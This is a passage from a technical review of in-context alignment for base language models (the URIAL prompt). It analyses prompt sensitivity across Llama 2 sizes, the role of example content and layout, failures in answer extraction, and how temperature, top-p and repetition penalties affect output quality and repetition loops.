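Huang and colleagues conclude from the shrinking spread that larger models are more robust. But the 70B scores all lie between 4.80 and 4.87 on a scale that stops at 5, so two prompts could differ noticeably in quality and still get almost the same score.

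Depth can test this because the 70B model has more room to improve on depth than on any other quality. The spread on depth is 0.23 points at 7B and 0.25 at 70B, so the larger model has no advantage there.

Another check is how far each configuration falls short of a perfect 5. Going from the best configuration to the worst increases the shortfall from 0.77 to 1.24 at 7B (about 61%), from 0.50 to 0.70 at 13B (about 40%), and from 0.13 to 0.20 at 70B (about 54%). By this measure, the 70B model is about as sensitive as the smaller models, although its differences are so small that chance could explain much of them.

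However, the ceiling can't explain everything, because it doesn't limit how far a score can fall. With URIAL's answers, both models' safety scores were close to 5. GPT-4's answers brought the 7B model's score as low as 2.75 in one configuration, but the 70B model's never fell below 4.92, so the larger model is more robust to this particular change.

The 70B model is no more robust than the smaller models to losing parts of the prompt. In the removal experiment, the gap between the best and worst scores among configurations with examples is 0.15 points at 7B, 0.06 at 13B and 0.10 at 70B. Among configurations without examples, the gap grows with size, from 1.34 to 1.51 to 2.07, because the 70B model has both the best score and the worst.

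Huang and colleagues also ran the default URIAL prompt on other tests at each model size, along with the configuration that had scored best on just-eval-instruct at that size. This alternative used plain labels instead of Markdown for the 7B model, ChatML for the 13B model, and ChatML with GPT-4's answers for the 70B model. Each cell gives the default first and the alternative second.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
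|---|---|---|---|
| just-eval-instruct (1–5) | 4.19 / 4.34 | 4.46 / 4.50 | 4.83 / 4.87 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 3.35 / 3.13 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 5.34 / 5.68 |
| IF-Eval, precise instructions (%) | 20.6 / 18.7 | 25.0 / 22.6 | 31.1 / 33.9 |
| Natural Questions, short facts (%) | 27.5 / 17.8 | 30.2 / 32.5 | 34.3 / 33.4 |
| T-Eval, tool use (0–100) | 28.0 / 30.8 | 45.5 / 35.7 | 46.9 / 57.9 |

The choice of prompt still matters at 70B. Two prompts that score only 0.04 points apart on just-eval-instruct differ by 11 points on T-Eval and 0.34 on MT-Bench. Whether the choice matters less than it does for smaller models depends on the test. As model size increases, the gap between prompts shrinks from 9.7 points to 0.9 on Natural Questions but grows from 2.8 to 11.0 on T-Eval. Both trends are uncertain because the alternative prompt differs from size to size and T-Eval used only 100 samples.

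The table also shows that a prompt's result on one test is a poor guide to its results on others. At both 7B and 13B, the prompt that did best on just-eval-instruct did worse than the default on three of the other four tests.

### What makes an example work

Zhao and colleagues tested which features of the examples matter by breaking them. They used two base models of similar size, Mistral 7B (v0.2) and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored their answers on the first turn of MT-Bench. One set of tests used URIAL's three examples. The other added three more, chosen because they raised the MT-Bench score.

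| Examples in the prompt | Mistral, three | Llama, three | Mistral, six | Llama, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Wrong answers of the right type | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Shuffled answers | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
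| Answers of the wrong type | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

With three examples, almost all of the benefit comes from the answers. Deleting the questions lowers the score by only 0.05 points for Mistral and 0.12 for Llama. With six examples, the drop grows to 0.41 and 0.83, so a model apparently learns something from seeing a question and its answer together.

Deleting the answers from the examples is worse than including no examples. The model may continue the list of questions, as it may after a question on its own.

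To shuffle the answers, Zhao and colleagues moved each one along by one place, so that the prompt contained exactly the same text but no question had its own answer. Llama's score with six examples fell from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. The model had presumably learned from the examples that a reply need not have anything to do with the question. (The drop may be slightly exaggerated, because the extra examples were a selection that favoured this test.)

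The remaining tests paired each example question with the answer to a different question. When the two questions came from the same category, such as coding, the answer had the right style but the wrong content. Three such examples did about as well as no examples, and six did clearly worse. When the questions came from different categories, the style was unsuitable too, and the score was the lowest in three of the four columns.

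The exact numbers are erratic. Going from three to six examples with answers of the wrong type lowered Mistral's score by 2.63 points but raised Llama's by 0.63, and MT-Bench is a small test. The general result is more secure, because shuffled answers and answers of the wrong type did worse than no examples in every column.

This is different from classification, where Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels in the examples hardly mattered, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A model that can already do the task can classify correctly despite wrong labels if the prompt shows which labels are possible. For a chat assistant, the sample answers are the main evidence of what the task is.

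Lin and colleagues concluded that URIAL is robust to the choice of examples after replacing its three examples with other good ones, presumably in the same style. With the new set, Mistral 7B scored 4.64 on just-eval-instruct instead of 4.63, and no single quality moved by more than 0.03. But in their tests on Llama 2 7B, three plainly written examples had scored far lower than URIAL, although URIAL's system prompt accounts for some of that difference.

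Zhao and colleagues' results on example quality support this reading. The researchers drew random sets of three examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 carefully built question-answer pairs. These sets did as well as URIAL's examples on Mistral and better on Llama. Random sets from Evol-Instruct, a larger, lower-quality collection, did worse than URIAL's examples on both models. The subject of an example therefore matters little as long as its answer is well written and fits the question.

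A set of three examples has no redundancy, though. If only one shows how to handle a dangerous request, changing that answer can alter the model's behaviour on a whole class of requests, as happened to the 7B and 13B models with GPT-4's answers.

In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest why different good examples have the same effect. They ran Llama 2 7B on 100 conversations, with and without examples in front, and measured how much the examples changed its next-token probabilities at each position. The changes were large at the separator (the tokens between the question and the answer) and in the first few tokens of the answer, but small later in the answer. When they compared two different sets of examples, the probabilities at the separator were nearly the same. They infer that the model stores a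 kind of summary of the task there, and that any suitable examples produce roughly the same summary.

This measurement uses finished answers, so it has the same weakness as Lin and colleagues' token comparison. But the team also tested the idea by generating new answers. Their method keeps the examples in the prompt for the first ten tokens of the answer and then removes them, while copying the model's internal state at the separator from the run with the examples. It scored higher than ordinary prompting and was up to 5.45 times faster. This supports the claim that the examples matter mainly at the start, although the copied state still carries some of their influence.

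None of these tests of content used a model larger than 13B, so we don't know whether a 70B base model would handle mismatched answers better.

### Layout and the kind of answer

In the chat tests above, the format makes little difference once the prompt includes examples. But the judge in those tests reads an answer of perhaps 200 words and can overlook small layout flaws. An answer with such flaws is more likely to fail a test that requires a particular word or a command in a set form.

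Huang and colleagues tested the 13B model with two prompts that differ only in format. Switching from Markdown to ChatML raised the just-eval-instruct score by 0.04 points. But in the part of T-Eval that tests whether the model follows instructions for using a tool, the same switch lowered the score from 75.5 to 22.0, which is a large drop even for a small sample.

Layout can matter even more when the prompt has no examples. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, with their fine-tuned counterparts. Each model had to predict a person's decision in a game, such as whether to accept or reject an offer. The prompt described the game and its history, then ended with an unfinished line of JSON, a common data format, in which the next entry had to be the decision.

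With this ending, the base models put about 90% of their probability on valid decision words. The figure fell below 10% when the ending was "Answer:" or "I". Some of the lost probability may have gone to other ways of expressing the same decision, so the drop may overstate how often the models failed to give one. Still, software that searched for "accept" or "reject" would have found neither most of the time.

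Changing the wording of the instruction did far less harm. Base models still produced enough valid decisions to analyse when prompted to act as a novice, an expert or a selfish player. As with URIAL, the pattern the model had to complete mattered more than the description of its role. An unfinished JSON entry seems to have some of the same effect as examples in a chat prompt, because it leaves only one plausible kind of continuation.

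Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied small changes of layout in 50 open models, including Qwen3 and OLMo 2. They gave each model multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Instead of just counting changed answers, they broke down the model's score for the correct answer into the effects of particular combinations of words. If a combination has effect *I* under one template and *I*′ under another, its instability is

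|*I* − *I*′| ÷ ½(|*I*| + |*I*′|).

The measure is 0 if an effect stays the same between templates and 2 if it changes sign. A model's sensitivity is the average of this measure over the combinations with the strongest effects. Sensitivity ranged from 1.27 to 1.75 across the 50 models, so much of what happens inside a model changes with the template even when its answer does not.

Almost all of the base models were more sensitive than their fine-tuned counterparts, and within a series, sensitivity fell as size increased. Examples reduced sensitivity in every model tested, and for most models the first example produced the largest drop. The same patterns appeared in open-ended tasks and with reworded prompts. These results are broader evidence than the Llama 2 experiment that larger models are more robust, and they don't depend on a judge's five-point scale. Models with lower sensitivity also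 gave more consistent answers, but the measure is indirect and can count internal changes that don't affect the answer and so make no difference to a user.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found no such benefit from size. They changed only the character that separates the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. On a test of common sense, the gap was 29.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70B version.

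These were all fine-tuned models, so the numbers may not carry over to base models. The gap between the best and worst of 30 characters also depends heavily on a single bad one. GPT-4o scored 33.0 with a question mark as the separator but averaged 69.3 over all the characters. Qin and colleagues averaged over five ordinary templates instead. Larger models could well be steadier across ordinary layouts and still fail badly on an unusual one, as the 70B Llama 2 model did without examples. Su and colleagues found that a line break works well as a separator. They also found that telling the model which separator the prompt uses improves scores, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

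Clearer divisions can also help with chat. Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn conversations to URIAL's single-turn examples and introduced each group with a line describing the kind of examples in it. The extra lines raised second-turn scores on MT-Bench from 5.88 to 6.31 for Mistral 7B and from 6.43 to 6.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. The benefit disappeared when six conversations were added instead of three.

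For newer base models, the evidence is mixed on whether to use the chat template of the fine-tuned counterpart. With the template, Qwen3 1.7B Base produced gibberish and the Qwen2.5-Math base models lost accuracy. But Shapira and colleagues' base models still predicted people's decisions better than their fine-tuned counterparts when both used the template. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models in both plain text and the chat template, and neither format created or removed the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. The template did change how firmly the models held to an answer. With the template, firmness on the study's scale fell from 3.5 to 2.1 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and rose from 5.0 to 5.9 for the fine-tuned 8B model.

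## How do the outputs fail, and why did a 70B model repeat the prompt?

With one prompt that Huang and colleagues tested, most of Llama 2 70B's answers were empty, although both smaller models answered normally. The cause was partly the model and partly the software that extracts the answer from its output.

### Finding the answer in the output

A fine-tuned assistant normally produces a special token when it has finished, and the software stops there. A base model often keeps writing after its answer. If the prompt looks like a list of questions and answers, the most likely text after one answer is another question, so the model makes one up and answers it too. The software therefore searches the output for an end marker and discards everything from the marker onward.

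The marker is often the label that introduces the next question. Han used a line break followed by "Question:" and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens. Without the line break, an answer that contained "Question:" in the middle of a sentence would be cut off there.

The outputs below are invented. The user asks how long to boil an egg, the prompt ends with the label "Answer:", and the end marker is "Query:".

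| Outcome | What the model writes | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | About eight minutes for a firm yolk. Query: How do I poach an egg? … | About eight minutes for a firm yolk. |
| Repeated prompt | Query: How long should I boil an egg? Answer: About eight minutes. … | Nothing |
| Endless output | About eight minutes. Then cool it in water. Then cool it in water. Then cool it in water. … | Everything up to the token limit |

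The good answer depends on the software cutting the output at a marker, because the model did not stop by itself. The output that repeats the prompt also contains a correct answer, but the marker comes before that answer, so the software discards it. The endless output never reaches a marker.

A base model can also give an empty answer even when its output isn't cut, by producing the end-of-text token immediately. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that this often happened when coding prompts ended in a closing row of backticks, probably because documents often end that way. The researchers deleted the closing backticks by hand before running the test. URIAL's Markdown prompt avoids this problem because its last row of backticks is an opening one.

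When the answer must be one of a few known words, researchers can measure the probability of each word instead of cutting text. Shapira and colleagues did this when they had models predict people's decisions in games. They excluded any pair of models that put less than 80% of its probability on the valid words, and four of their 14 prompt variants left too few pairs to analyse. This method doesn't work for chat, where almost any text could be an answer.

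### The 161 empty answers

The prompt that failed at 70B had URIAL's system prompt but no Markdown or examples. Its instruction places queries under the label "Query:" and responses under "Answer:". The user's request then appears under "Query:", and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

The 70B model scored 1.74 with this prompt, against 3.10 for the 7B model and 3.56 for the 13B model. Huang and colleagues found that 161 of the 70B model's 200 outputs started again from "Query:" instead of responding to the request. The software cut these outputs off at that point, which left them empty. The 70B model's answers averaged eight words, compared with 77 for the 13B model and 160 for the 7B model.

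Putting back either of the missing parts solved the problem.

| Prompt given to Llama 2 70B | Score | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 1.74 | 8 |
| System prompt and Markdown | 3.81 | 94 |
| System prompt and examples | 4.77 | 170 |
| All three parts | 4.83 | 175 |

Almost none of the outputs were close to the average length of eight words. If the empty answers counted as zero words, the other 39 must have averaged about 40. The average score also combines empty and non-empty answers. If those 39 answers were as good as the model's answers with Markdown, the empty ones must have averaged roughly 1.2, close to the minimum of 1. The empty answers alone can therefore explain the low score, although the non-empty answers seem to have been rather short.

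This configuration's safety score was 1.55. Only 100 of the requests were ordinary, so at least 61 of the 161 empty answers were replies to unsafe requests. For the average to be 1.55, the judge must have given those empty answers less than 2 on average, even though an empty answer can't help anyone do harm. The low score therefore does not mean that the model wrote dangerous text.

### The model's error and the software's

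The model first erred by repeating the prompt. The software then discarded everything after the repeated label, and whether that did any damage depends on what the model wrote next. According to Huang and colleagues, the model behaved like a base model with no added prompt, so the discarded text probably had little value. If the judge had read the full outputs, the score might have been close to the 2.12 for a bare question.

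A more careful program would remove any copy of the prompt from the start of the output before looking for the end marker. This would recover an answer like the invented one in the table above, but it wouldn't help if the model kept repeating the question.

In other tests, the model answered correctly and the software caused the whole failure. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of open models, added a reading test called DROP in November 2023. Its questions require counting or sorting facts from a passage, and the score depends on how closely the answer's words match the correct ones. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on every other test.

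The software treated a full stop as the end of an answer, so it cut 12.25 to 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. The better models also followed the pattern of the examples in the prompt and wrote a new passage after answering. The software kept that text up to the first full stop, and the extra words lowered the score. Mistral 7B, for instance, correctly answered "10" and then began a passage about a basketball team, as a user pointed out in Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023). When Hugging Face cut the saved outputs at the first line break instead, the scores became consistent with the models' results on other tests. A full correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so the company removed DROP from the ranking.

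The same ranking used a colon as an end marker for GSM8K, the school mathematics test. In Hugging Face's *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user described a model that had to average three typing speeds. It found the missing speed, wrote that the next step was to add the three speeds and divide by 3, and then wrote a colon. The cut at the colon removed the calculation and the correct answer, 52, so the software marked the output wrong. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* later acknowledged that this marker had unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models.

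These errors can distort comparisons of model sizes because they did not affect all models equally. On DROP, the models that copied the prompt's format most faithfully lost the most points, so a bad end marker can make a better model score below a weaker one.

### Why the 70B model may have repeated the prompt

Huang and colleagues treat the case as a sign that in-context alignment can be unstable, but they did not test what caused it. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

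The repetition may have been a reasonable way to continue the document. The instruction introduces a list of conversations, but the prompt contains a single query and a blank answer. If the page is a form with blank fields, the next item is another "Query:". Markdown would make this reading less likely by opening a block that needs text, and examples would do so by showing three completed answers. This explanation is consistent with either addition solving the problem, but it doesn't explain why the two smaller models answered the same prompt.

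Newer base models also continue prompts they should answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* calls such prompts "completion traps". One asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and ended with the remark that she didn't know what to do. Llama 3.1 8B added a question about how she could decide on her next steps. Gemma 3 12B wrote grading instructions that offered partial credit for good ideas, as if the prompt came from an exam. Qwen3 8B wrote an unrelated fragment about attracting donors.

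Large models can also get stuck repeating text. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) describes models that see the text before and after a gap and have to write the missing part. A model that fails to stop at the end of the gap may copy the text that follows and then repeat it indefinitely. The researchers were surprised to see this even in large models, and they attribute it to the models' ability to match patterns. Filling a gap is a different task from answering a question, so this is only a precedent. A closer one is Liu and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-V3-Base, their largest model, was the least likely to answer a bare question.

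Compression may also help explain the repetition, since Huang and colleagues compressed only the 70B model. Compression alone can't explain it, because the same compressed model wrote answers of ordinary length whenever the prompt included Markdown or examples. Lin and colleagues also compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, and with the Markdown format alone its answers averaged 167 words. But the rounding in compression slightly changes the probability of every token, which could be enough to change the output when two continuations are almost equally likely.

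Greedy decoding would then turn that close decision into a failure on nearly every request. For request *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model begins its output with "Query", and let *a*ᵢ be the probability of the most likely alternative. Greedy decoding repeats the prompt whenever *p*ᵢ > *a*ᵢ, however small the difference, while plain random sampling repeats it in a fraction *p*ᵢ of attempts. If *p*ᵢ were 0.30 and *a*ᵢ were 0.25 on each of the 161 requests, greedy decoding would fail on all of them, but sampling would fail on about 48. The count of 161 therefore doesn't show that the model had a strong tendency to repeat the prompt.

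Lin and colleagues also used greedy decoding, but with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Huang and colleagues mention no such penalty. Since "Query" already appears in the prompt, a penalty might have prevented the failure.

Finally, all three models belong to the Llama 2 family and only one failed, so the cause could be a peculiarity of that model unrelated to its size.

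### A test that would separate the causes

To find the cause, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the same 200 requests and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Run the 70B model uncompressed, and compress the 7B and 13B models to 4 bits | If compression is to blame, the 70B model answers normally or the smaller models start to repeat |
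| Draw several random samples for each request | If greedy decoding is to blame, most samples contain an answer |
| Remove the sentence about a list of conversations, or rename the labels | If the model is continuing a document, the repetition becomes much rarer, even without compression |
| Give the same prompt to several sizes of other model families | If the problem is specific to Llama 2 70B, large models in other families answer normally |

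The first and third changes should also be tried together, since compression may matter only when the wording already makes repetition likely. None of the original eight configurations uses the plain "Query:" and "Answer:" labels alone, without the system prompt or the examples, so it is unclear whether the instruction triggered the repetition or merely failed to prevent it.

A researcher could run the quickest version of this test without generating any answers, by comparing *p*ᵢ with *a*ᵢ at the first position of each output, with and without compression. If "Query" was much more probable in both cases, compression would be an unlikely cause and random sampling would help little. If the two probabilities were nearly equal and compression reversed their order, the failure would be mostly an artifact of the set-up. Reading the discarded text would show whether any of the 161 outputs went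 on to answer the question.

### Endless output and unrequested code in small models

Small models have other problems, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted two that make an output unusable. They called an output endless if it filled the limit of 2,048 tokens, usually by repeating itself. They also counted computer code as an error when the request was outside the test's coding category. They used greedy decoding, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 for the base models.

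Each cell below gives the percentage of outputs that were endless, then the percentage that contained unrequested code. "Bare" means a prompt with no instruction or examples.

| Model | Bare | URIAL | Fine-tuned counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.75 / 19.00 | 13.40 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.50 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 13.50 / 23.50 | 5.50 / 0.10 | 2.10 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.40 / 0.50 | 1.90 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.50 |
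| EuroLLM 9B | 2.00 / 0.20 | 1.30 / 0.10 | 3.80 / 0.10 |

Without examples, the two failures together affected 23.75% of outputs from Llama 3.2 1B and 37.00% from EuroLLM 1.7B. The medium-sized models failed about 2% of the time. Most of the small models' failures were unrequested code, which URIAL almost eliminated. Three sample answers in ordinary prose are apparently enough to get even a 1B model to write prose.

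URIAL was much less effective at getting small models to stop. It reduced endless output by more than half for EuroLLM 1.7B but nearly tripled it for Llama 3.2 1B. The rate also rose from 1.40% to 1.90% for the 8B Llama model, but those figures are too close to distinguish on a test of this size.

The increase at 1B is probably real, although the two rates may not cover the same requests. A rate of 4.75% is impossible with 1,000 requests but corresponds to 38 out of 800, so it may leave out the 200 unsafe requests. The URIAL rate fits 134 out of 1,000. If URIAL had made no difference on the ordinary requests, 96 of the 200 unsafe ones would have produced endless output. That seems unlikely, because refusals tend to be short.

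URIAL's examples may contribute to the increase by encouraging numbered lists, which have no natural end. Even a large model can start repeating itself in a list. Lin and colleagues show Llama 2 70B answering a request for a murder-mystery twist with ten ideas. The last five repeat the same sentence, changing only whether the killer was previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect and so on. The 70B model stopped at ten, but a 1B model might keep going. Ponce and Etchegoyhen did not analyse what the endless outputs contained.

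Fine-tuned models can also fail to stop. The fine-tuned EuroLLM 9B produced endless output on 3.80% of requests, a higher rate than its base model had with either URIAL or the bare request.

A medium-sized model can fail as often as a small one when the request is in a language other than English. With bare requests, EuroLLM 9B produced unusable output 19.10% of the time in French and 15.20% in Spanish, mostly because it wrote unrequested code. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 4.48% and 4.10%. URIAL eliminated the unrequested code in both languages. The remaining failures were endless outputs, at 2.40% in French and 1.70% in Spanish for EuroLLM, and 1.60% and 0.40% for Llama.

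### Comparing the two patterns

The small models failed fairly often with both kinds of prompt. Llama 2 70B failed on four out of five requests with one prompt, and the average length of its answers does not suggest a similar failure with any other. The examples that prevented the 70B model's failure prevented only some of the small models' failures.

The two teams counted different things, which limits this comparison. An empty answer doesn't fill the token limit or contain code, so Ponce and Etchegoyhen's method would have missed the 161 failures. Huang and colleagues did not count endless outputs, but the average output lengths they reported suggest that Llama 2 7B may have had trouble stopping. With Markdown, URIAL's system prompt and GPT-4's sample answers, its outputs averaged 406 words, compared with 284 at 13B and 188 at 70B. The 7B outputs nevertheless scored lowest for depth. A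 minority of endless outputs would produce this pattern, but so would long-winded answers.

The patterns also differ in how easily a user would notice them. A trial of ten random requests would almost certainly expose an 80% failure rate, but at a 13.4% rate, about a quarter of such trials would show no failures. A trial on the 70B model would have to use the exact prompt that the user planned to keep, because this failure occurred despite the model's good results with other prompts.

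## How much of the result comes from decoding settings?

Studies of in-context alignment mostly vary three decoding settings: temperature, top-p and the repetition penalty.

### Temperature, top-p and the repetition penalty

The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, which can be positive or negative. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

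*T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. By convention, *T* = 0 means greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens before the software draws one at random. At a top-p of 0.9, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, and draws from those. At a top-p of 1, it keeps all the tokens.

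The repetition penalty θ lowers the score of any token that has already appeared:

*z*ᵢ′ = *z*ᵢ / θ if *z*ᵢ ≥ 0, and *z*ᵢ′ = *z*ᵢ × θ if *z*ᵢ < 0

A repetition penalty of 1 changes nothing. The formula handles negative scores separately because dividing them by a number above 1 would raise them. Hugging Face's implementation counts tokens in the prompt as having appeared.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, one repeated and one new, and the repeated token's raw score is 1 point higher. The table shows the effect of a repetition penalty of 1.15 at three levels of the raw scores, with temperature set to 1.

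| Scores (repeated, new) | Repeated token's probability before | Its score after the penalty | Its probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 73% | 8.70 | 42% |
| 2, 1 | 73% | 1.74 | 68% |
| −10, −11 | 73% | −11.50 | 38% |

The model made the same prediction in all three rows, but greedy decoding would switch to the new token only in the first and third. The penalty depends on where a model's scores lie relative to zero, which is arbitrary because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

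Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that the share of repeated tokens with positive scores ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Hollows then ran five models twice with a repetition penalty of 1.3, once with 5 points added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty the two runs would be identical, but with it they differed on 58% to 96% of tokens. A fixed penalty therefore has a different strength on each model, which may explain some of the differences between model families on MT-Bench.

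Small changes in the penalty also matter. If a repeated token has a score of 20, a penalty of 1.1 lets a new token overtake it even if the new token scored up to 1.8 points lower, which made it about a sixth as likely before the penalty. With a penalty of 1.15, the new token can score up to 2.6 points lower, or about a fourteenth as likely.

### The base model with and without the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral 7B v0.2 on the first turn of MT-Bench across a range of temperatures and top-p values, with the penalty fixed at 1.15. At temperature 0, the base model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

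The unprompted model's score depended heavily on the settings, especially temperature. With URIAL, almost all settings gave similar scores. The exception was temperature 1 with top-p 1, probably because it lets the model sample very unlikely tokens, and a single bad token can make the rest of the answer worse. The fine-tuned model's score was stable across all settings.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the test without a penalty. The base model's scores again varied with temperature and top-p, with and without URIAL. The unprompted model could still follow instructions at favourable settings, so this ability does not depend on the penalty. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern. The settings strongly affected the unprompted model, had less effect with URIAL, and had little effect on the fine-tuned model.

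URIAL and a low temperature seem to have partly overlapping effects, since either one keeps the model's output from drifting off track. If a researcher tested URIAL with greedy decoding and the unprompted model with random sampling, some of the prompt's apparent benefit would come from the decoding settings.

Isolating the prompt's effect requires keeping the decoding settings the same. In the next table, all tests use greedy decoding, with a repetition penalty of 1.15 in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 1.1 in Lin and colleagues' tests. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the percentage of 805 requests on which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

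| Test | Base model | No examples | URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.52 | 6.99 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.25 | 6.95 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 5.68 | 5.55 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.17 | 5.31 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 2.92 | 8.22 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.99 | 7.28 |
| just-eval-instruct | Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 |
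| just-eval-instruct | Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 |

(The first row differs slightly from the 6.61 and 7.00 above, although the settings are the same. Zhao and colleagues attribute small differences of this kind to the judge.)

On MT-Bench, the prompt adds 0.5 to 0.7 points on the first turn and has no clear effect on the second, so URIAL's score of 7, taken alone, greatly overstates the prompt's effect. On AlpacaEval, the prompt more than doubles the win rate, so greedy decoding alone does not make a base model competitive. On just-eval-instruct, the settings were the same with and without URIAL, so they can't explain the gains of about 1.4 points at both sizes. Much of that gain is in safety, which MT-Bench barely tests, and Llama 2 7B is also weaker than the two models Zhao and colleagues used.

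Decoding settings therefore account for much of the MT-Bench score of an unprompted 7B or 8B model from 2024, but not for URIAL's original results on Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues ran their grid of settings only on models up to 8B, so it doesn't show whether larger base models are less sensitive to temperature.

### Why greedy decoding produces loops

Greedy decoding gives a base model its best chance of a coherent answer, but it also makes endless repetition more likely. Once a sentence has appeared twice, the text looks like a document that repeats itself, so a third copy becomes more likely, and each further copy strengthens the pattern. Researchers usually attribute this to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

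Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied why models can't get out of a loop once it has started. Let *Q*ₙ be the probability that the model completes another copy after *n* copies. The probability that the loop lasts for at least *m* more copies is

*Q*ₙ × *Q*ₙ₊₁ × … × *Q*ₙ₊ₘ₋₁.

If every *Q* were 0.99, the loop would have a 61% chance of lasting another 50 copies. At 0.999 the chance would be 95%.

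The decoding settings can raise these probabilities to exactly 1. Chen and Wang call a position in the loop locked when the settings leave only the token that continues the loop. Sampling from the model's full probabilities never locks a position, because every other token still has a nonzero probability. Top-p at 0.9 locks a position once the looping token reaches a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding locks it as soon as the looping token is more probable than any other token. When every position is locked and stays locked, the loop continues until the token limit.

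Chen and Wang tested eleven fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by giving them up to 200 copies of a passage. By the end, the typical looping token had a probability above 99.7% in every model. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were still locked into the loop over the last ten copies. The study included no base models, but they probably loop the same way because the mechanism comes from next-token prediction.

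A mild repetition penalty often fails to break a loop because it lowers a token's score by the same factor whether the token has appeared once or 200 times, while the model's probability of continuing the loop keeps rising. In ten of the eleven models Chen and Wang tested with top-p at 0.9, 31% to 99% of passages were locked in loops even with a penalty of 1.1 on tokens from the last 64 positions. This may be why Ponce and Etchegoyhen found endless output from their base models despite a penalty of 1.1.

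Random sampling is only a partial cure. Chen and Wang gave Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, both fine-tuned, prompts for structured text such as tables, lists and JSON, and drew 360 outputs from each model at each setting. These are the numbers that looped until the limit:

| Setting | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's recommended settings (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
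| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Truncation here means top-p and, for Qwen, also a cap on the number of candidate tokens. Removing it prevents locking, but at temperature 0.6 the chance of escape is often so small that the loop still continues to the output limit. Temperature 1 works much better, but the base model did badly at that temperature even with URIAL. Llama's structured answers also got worse, and the average share of requested items it produced fell from 66.1% to 46.7%.

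Loops were much more common in structured text than in prose. At the recommended settings, 21% of Qwen3 4B's structured outputs and 16% of Llama's contained a loop, compared with 0% and 7% of their prose outputs. This supports the idea that URIAL's numbered lists contribute to endless output in small models.

Larger models still loop, but less often. On one set of prompts, Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6% of outputs from Qwen3 4B and 4.5% from the newer Qwen3.6 35B. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues also found lower rates at larger sizes in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), but fine-tuned models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, both compressed to 4 bits, still looped.

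### What a repetition penalty costs

A penalty also discourages necessary repetition. Code reuses variable names and indentation, and JSON reuses quotation marks, commas and brackets.

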